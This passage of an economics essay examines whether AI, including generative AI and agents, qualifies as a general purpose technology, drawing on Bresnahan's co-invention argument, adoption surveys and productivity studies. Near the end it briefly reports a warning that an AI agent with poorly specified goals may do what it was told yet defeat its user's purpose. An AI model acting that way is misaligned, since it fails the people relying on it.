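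The researchers then estimated how much 2,400 leading websites and smartphone apps were worth to their firms in 2013, and classified each as incremental or novel. Incremental co-invention accounted for about 6 per cent of the value. Even if all the value of smaller sites and apps outside the sample were incremental, its share would be below 18 per cent. Four media and entertainment industries and retail trade accounted for 97 per cent of the value from novel co-invention, and targeted advertising was the largest source. Healthcare and most of manufacturing were absent. Novel co-invention was concentrated around San Francisco, New York, Seattle and Los Angeles, while incremental co-invention was spread widely.

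This is a reason to doubt that AI in ready-made software will bring the boom. If every firm in an industry buys the same sales software with the same AI features, most of the gains will probably be incremental. Gains comparable to those of the platforms would require novel co-invention, which was rare on the web and largely confined to industries that sell to consumers.

Private value differs from economic growth, however. When every radio station puts its programmes online, listeners benefit even though no station gains much on its rivals. Conversely, some of an advertising platform's profit is revenue that newspapers used to earn. The 6 per cent figure may therefore understate what incremental co-invention contributes to the economy, and small savings in every hospital and factory could still add up to a large gain.

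The results may also not apply to AI. They cover consumer technologies in a single year and measure success by what leading websites and apps earned or attracted. A hospital that halved its waiting times with AI would not appear in such data. Healthcare may have been absent because a website can do little for a patient with a shadow on the lung, whereas software that reads X-rays can help. The Digitopoly column says only that researchers could track AI projects in the same way if the pattern continues. By 2013 firms had been experimenting with the commercial web for almost twenty years, while Greenstein told the Technology Policy Institute that AI was still early in a process lasting a decade or several. He named only two new kinds of application that people were clearly paying for, coding assistants and general-purpose language assistants.

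## How the argument was received and what later evidence shows

Few economists have discussed Bresnahan's article in print. In August 2025, about two years after the article came out, EconPapers, an online index of economics research, listed four works citing it. That count leaves out works outside the index and any later ones, including two of the papers below.

Halaburda and colleagues, who edited the issue in which the article appeared, devote three sentences of their introduction to it. There they write that AI may lead to "dramatic productivity growth", whereas Bresnahan is confident of a growth boom only if uses like the early ones spread throughout the economy, and he does not predict that they will. Their three sentences omit digital transformation, the obstacle his abstract stresses, and they instead mention that few firms have adopted AI so far. Elsewhere in the introduction they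 write that AI-enabled prediction "can reasonably be categorized as a general purpose technology", citing Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's 1995 article, although Bresnahan treats that as still to come.

Jeffrey Prince, one of the editors, was more careful at the Technology Policy Institute's Aspen panel in August 2024. Asked whether AI is a GPT, he said he tended to believe it is, but that it had not "been unlocked yet". He said Bresnahan's article gives reasons to worry about how well AI will spread, and he saw a very large upside if companies overcome the obstacles. He called the evidence at the time clear for particular jobs, such as customer support and medical coding, and mixed at the macro level.

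In a 2025 working paper, Baily and colleagues cited Bresnahan's article for its account of the adoption of machine learning. They added that machine learning spread beyond digital firms only around 2018, nearly ten years after the internet giants began using it at scale. In their 2026 article, they moved the citation to a list of "headwinds" that could hold back productivity. They wrote that it is an open question whether firms will make the organisational changes that generative AI needs to be a "true GPT".

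Castellacci's reading that co-invention is the bottleneck fits the abstract, since digital transformation consists largely of inventive work by users. But it may understate what companies that sell AI could do, because some of the innovations Bresnahan calls for could come from them.

### The case that generative AI already qualifies

Calvino and colleagues, writing for the OECD, and Baily and colleagues both judge generative AI favourably. Their verdicts seem to answer Bresnahan's title directly, so it matters what they count as evidence for each of the three features.

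The case that generative AI is a general purpose technology is strongest on improvement. The computing power used to train AI models grew 4.4-fold a year between 2010 and May 2024, according to PPC Land's *Generative AI shows characteristics of general purpose technology*, a trade-press summary of the OECD study. But computing power is an input, and Baily and colleagues point out that productivity rises only when people can do more with the same inputs. They have better evidence of that. The cost of training a model of a given size halved about every eight months through 2024, and the Nvidia chips introduced that year produced text roughly four times as fast as earlier ones for about the same power. Bresnahan's argument is consistent with all of this evidence.

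The evidence on pervasiveness is weaker. Calvino and colleagues found generative AI patents in 21 areas between 2000 and 2023, including 32,780 applications in software, 5,994 in life and medical sciences and 1,420 in banking and finance. These patents show that inventors see uses for generative AI in many industries, but they don't measure adoption. Only 8 per cent of firms in OECD countries used any kind of AI in 2023. In 2025, Baily and colleagues wrote that wide adoption was the hardest of the three criteria to argue generative AI had met. They calculated that computing and mathematical occupations accounted for 37 per cent of requests to Anthropic's Claude but only 3.4 per cent of employment.

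Calvino and colleagues measured innovational complementarity by looking at which later patents cite generative AI patents. More than 80 per cent of the generative AI patents from 2010 to 2020 were cited within three years, and the citing patents covered more fields of technology than the originals. The researchers also found generative AI patents that cite other inventions which had themselves cited earlier generative AI patents. This is a clever way to look for feedback between a general technology and its applications. But much co-invention is not patentable, such as a hospital's decision to reserve scanner time for urgent patients. The patents also date from before ChatGPT.

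Baily and colleagues list new products and processes instead. They count ChatGPT as a knock-on innovation because it made existing models much easier to use. They also count coding assistants, software for robots, and AI agents, which pursue a goal through many steps without constant instruction. Most of these come from companies that sell AI. Their main source on changes in how firms organise themselves is a 2020 book about earlier AI systems. In 2025 they wrote that it "remains to be seen" what share of organisations can justify the digital transformation that generative AI needs.

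These economists mostly test whether the technology has the properties of a GPT, while Bresnahan asks what would have to happen before those properties produced growth across the economy. Calvino and colleagues find that generative AI has "considerable potential to qualify" as a GPT, and Baily and colleagues also conclude in their 2026 article that it has the potential to be one. In a shorter paper, Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2026) go further, writing in *Generative AI* that emerging evidence indicates that it is a GPT.

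A technology can have the potential to be a GPT for decades before it becomes one. The economist Adam Blandin says in the Brookings podcast *Why is the U.S. outpacing European countries in AI adoption?* (2026) that electric motors were widely available in the 1880s, but the productivity gains began to appear only in the 1920s. An economist in 1890 could have correctly said both that electricity had the potential to be a GPT and that factories had not yet made it one.

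### How many firms use AI

The latest figures differ so much that they can support almost any view of how far AI has spread:

| Measure | Share |
|---|---|
| US firms using AI to produce goods or services | 7% |
| US firms using AI in any business function | 17% |
| US firms using AI, Census Bureau survey, March 2026 | about 17% |
| Firms using AI, McKinsey survey, November 2025 | 88% |
| US workers using generative AI in their jobs, early 2026 | 43% |
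| US workers using AI at work daily, Gallup, late 2025 | 13% |

The first two figures come from a 2026 study by Alexander Bick, Blandin and co-authors, which Castellacci cites to show how much survey results depend on the wording of the question. A company whose marketing staff use AI to write advertisements could answer no to the narrower question and yes to the broader one. Wording may also explain some of the apparent growth in the Census Bureau's figures, from 9.7 per cent in August 2025 to about 17 per cent in March 2026. The earlier question was about producing goods or services, so the two figures are comparable only if the later question was the same. McKinsey's figure of 88 per cent is high because, as Baily and colleagues explain, its respondents are mainly large corporations, whereas the Census Bureau samples firms of all sizes.

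Even by the broader Census measure, more than four-fifths of American firms did not use AI, as far as their survey respondents knew. Employees may have been using it without telling anyone, but that is unlikely to have changed how the firm works. The figures therefore support Bresnahan in one respect, because a firm that does not use AI cannot have co-invented anything with it.

Adoption surveys provide little detail about how firms use AI. They would count an insurer that buys an assistant to draft emails and one that rebuilds its claims department around AI equally as adopters, so the usual statistics could miss a boom in co-invention. Castellacci reviewed 44 recent studies of AI in firms and found that 35 examined adoption, 9 examined the invention of AI, and none examined co-invention. No study recorded whether an application was new to its market or only to the firm using it, and only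 four recorded what the AI was for. Castellacci also examined inventories of individual applications, including 3,611 reported by US federal agencies, but these did not record novelty either.

Castellacci's way of counting co-invention also poses a problem for studying economic growth. His typology counts an application as co-invention only if it is new to its market, and as ordinary adoption once competitors copy it. This makes sense for studying which firms gain an advantage, but for growth, the copying matters at least as much as the first use. The copier may also have to redo much of the inventive work, as Bresnahan and Greenstein suspected of computer users. Castellacci would class the tenth hospital to reorganise its scanner bookings around AI as an adopter, even though its managers would still have had to decide which patients should wait.

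### What the productivity studies found

Productivity might show whether firms are reorganising, even if adoption counts can't. Bick said on the podcast that industries with adoption 10 percentage points higher had cumulative productivity growth 2 to 5 percentage points higher since 2022, after allowing for the usual differences between industries and countries. He stressed that this is a correlation and can't simply be scaled up to the whole economy.

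In the same study, workers who used AI spent a little over three hours a week with it and said it saved them almost two. If 10 more workers in every 100 each saved two hours of a 40-hour week, the industry would save only half a per cent of its working time. Assuming the adoption rate refers to workers, the correlation is four to ten times too large for time savings alone to explain. Companies in these industries may be gaining in ways that individual workers don't notice, perhaps including better organisation. It is at least as likely that the industries quickest to adopt AI were growing faster for other reasons. Blandin thought a lot of the gains so far were probably coming within existing workflows, and that companies still had to work out whether to reorganise.

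Babina, He and Jiang (2026), in *Canaries in the Gold Mine*, provide the best evidence for Bresnahan's emphasis on what firms build around AI. They measured each firm's investment in AI by its employment of people with AI skills, from machine learning to agents, and compared it with the firm's productivity. Their sample consists of public companies, according to the University of Maryland's *Understanding Firms' AI Efforts and Their Economic Impact*. Long (2026) reports the main results for 2018 to 2024 in *Fact of the Week*, a summary for the think tank ITIF. At firms where the share of AI workers grew one standard deviation faster, sales per worker grew 6.2 percentage points more over the six years, or roughly one extra point a year. Total factor productivity, the output a firm gets from all its inputs together, grew 7.5 points more over the same period.

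Babina and colleagues found no such association over the previous decade. They trace the recent productivity gains to "organization capital", meaning lasting, firm-specific knowledge that is built through experience and makes production more efficient. Using descriptions of what workers do, they found that about 58 percent of AI jobs helped to build organization capital, compared with 31 percent of other jobs. Those AI jobs accounted for the gains, which took several years to build up. These findings are close to what one would expect if Bresnahan is right that the large returns come from rebuilding the firm's processes and data.

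The study has limits as a test of his argument. Firms that hire more AI specialists may differ from their rivals in other ways that raise productivity, although Long reports that earlier trends, acquisitions, offshoring and industry or pandemic shocks do not explain the results. Job descriptions show that people were working on systems and processes, but not how much that work changed the firm. The gains were also especially strong at companies that started with less organisation capital, which fits poorly with the idea that AI mainly benefits firms that completed their digital transformation before it arrived.

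Public companies that hire AI specialists are also unusual. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 750 corporate executives for *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* and found that more than half of their firms had invested in AI, though many smaller ones were only beginning. The executives reported productivity gains, the largest in finance and high-skill services. Waddell and Weitz, two of the researchers, describe adoption among typical firms as widespread but shallow, and say that measured gains lag behind those executives perceive. Most adopters rent what they need from AI suppliers and build little themselves.

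Renting AI may not be enough to raise a firm's productivity. Castellacci cites a study of French firms by Calvino and Fontanelli. After the researchers adjusted for the kinds of firm that choose to develop their own AI, those firms still showed productivity gains, but firms that bought AI did not. In a McKinsey survey that Baily and colleagues cite, 80 per cent of firms using generative AI reported no tangible effect on company-wide earnings.

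Even real gains at many firms might not produce the boom described in Bresnahan's abstract. Baily and colleagues note that earlier digital technologies, including machine learning, already contribute to productivity growth, and that their contribution may be fading. Generative AI would have to match that contribution just to keep productivity growth at its current rate. Bresnahan made a similar point on the Aspen panel when he called the AI revolution so far "basically a continuation" of the computer and communications revolution.

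### Could AI agents do the co-invention?

Everything so far assumes that people have to do the co-inventing. That was safe to assume when AI could only make predictions or answer questions, but programmers now hand whole tasks to agents. Baily and colleagues cite Anthropic's Claude Code, which reads and changes files by itself to find errors, restructure programs and run tests. Much of the work of fitting AI to a company is writing software, so agents could make co-invention considerably cheaper.

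How much cheaper software helps depends on the project's other costs. Suppose an insurer would gain 8 by handling claims in a new way, which requires 4 of software work and 6 of reorganisation. The total cost is 10, so the project does not go ahead. If agents reduce the software cost to 1, the total falls to 7 and the project becomes worthwhile, even though reorganisation still costs 6. But if the software cost 2 and the reorganisation 9, the project would not be worthwhile even if agents cut the software cost to zero. In general, if software makes up a share *w* of the total cost and agents reduce the software cost by a fraction *r*, the total falls by a fraction *wr*. In the first case *w* is 0.4 and *r* is 0.75, so the total falls by 30 per cent.

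Cheaper software could therefore lead firms to start many projects that were previously not quite worthwhile. It would probably help least with the projects that Bresnahan and Greenstein found slowest in the 1990s, whose difficulties were mostly organisational. But even there, sites with complex systems waited longer if they had written more of their own software, so faster programming might have helped them too.

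AI agents may also help with the reorganisation. An agent could study an insurer's past claims, propose a new procedure and estimate how many staff each step would need. Managers would still have to decide which claims the company pays without human review, answer for the results, and persuade the staff whose jobs change to accept the new procedure. Better analysis could shorten the arguments over these decisions.

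More radically, agents might make much of the rebuilding unnecessary. Older AI tools needed orderly data and digital processes. An agent that can read scanned letters and use the same screens as an employee could work in an organisation that has neither. Baily and colleagues mention agents that make medical appointments, follow up on treatment and submit insurance claims. If a clinic could hand over these tasks without changing anything else, that would be an exception to Bresnahan's claim that every path to wider use includes digital transformation.

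Blandin's history of electricity suggests a limit to this approach. Factories first replaced the steam engine with one large electric motor and kept the shafts and belts, which did little for productivity. An agent that takes over a clerk's tasks in an otherwise unchanged clinic looks much like that motor. But the comparison may be too pessimistic. The motor only supplied power, while an agent could replace a large part of the office labour, which might be worth a great deal even if the clinic never reorganised. The clinic would still need some way to catch the agent's mistakes. Baily and colleagues warned in 2025 that agents need programming and testing, and that their goals are hard to specify correctly, so an agent may do what it was told and still defeat the user's purpose.

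Little evidence has come yet from firms outside the technology industry. The effects are clearest in coding. In one experiment that Baily and colleagues cite, programmers with an AI assistant finished tasks 56 per cent faster, and a 2026 study by Crane and Soto found that growth in demand for coders slowed noticeably after ChatGPT's release. These results show that software work is changing, but not that hospitals or insurers are reorganising any faster. Babina and colleagues include agent skills in their measure, but their productivity results stop in 2024. In the three non-technology sectors that Baily and colleagues studied (healthcare, finance and electricity), companies were experimenting with generative AI but often faced regulation, skill shortages and high costs.

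Castellacci thinks agents are too new for researchers to have documented them well. His collection of real applications includes one by Genshukai and Fujitsu that uses agents in a hospital, which he classifies as co-invention. The World Economic Forum chose the cases in this collection for their demonstrated impact, so they are not typical. His classification also means that the organisation, not the agents, found the new use for AI. To show that agents can do the co-inventing, researchers would need to compare similar hospitals with and without agents, and measure how long each takes to get from buying the technology to changing how patients move through the building.
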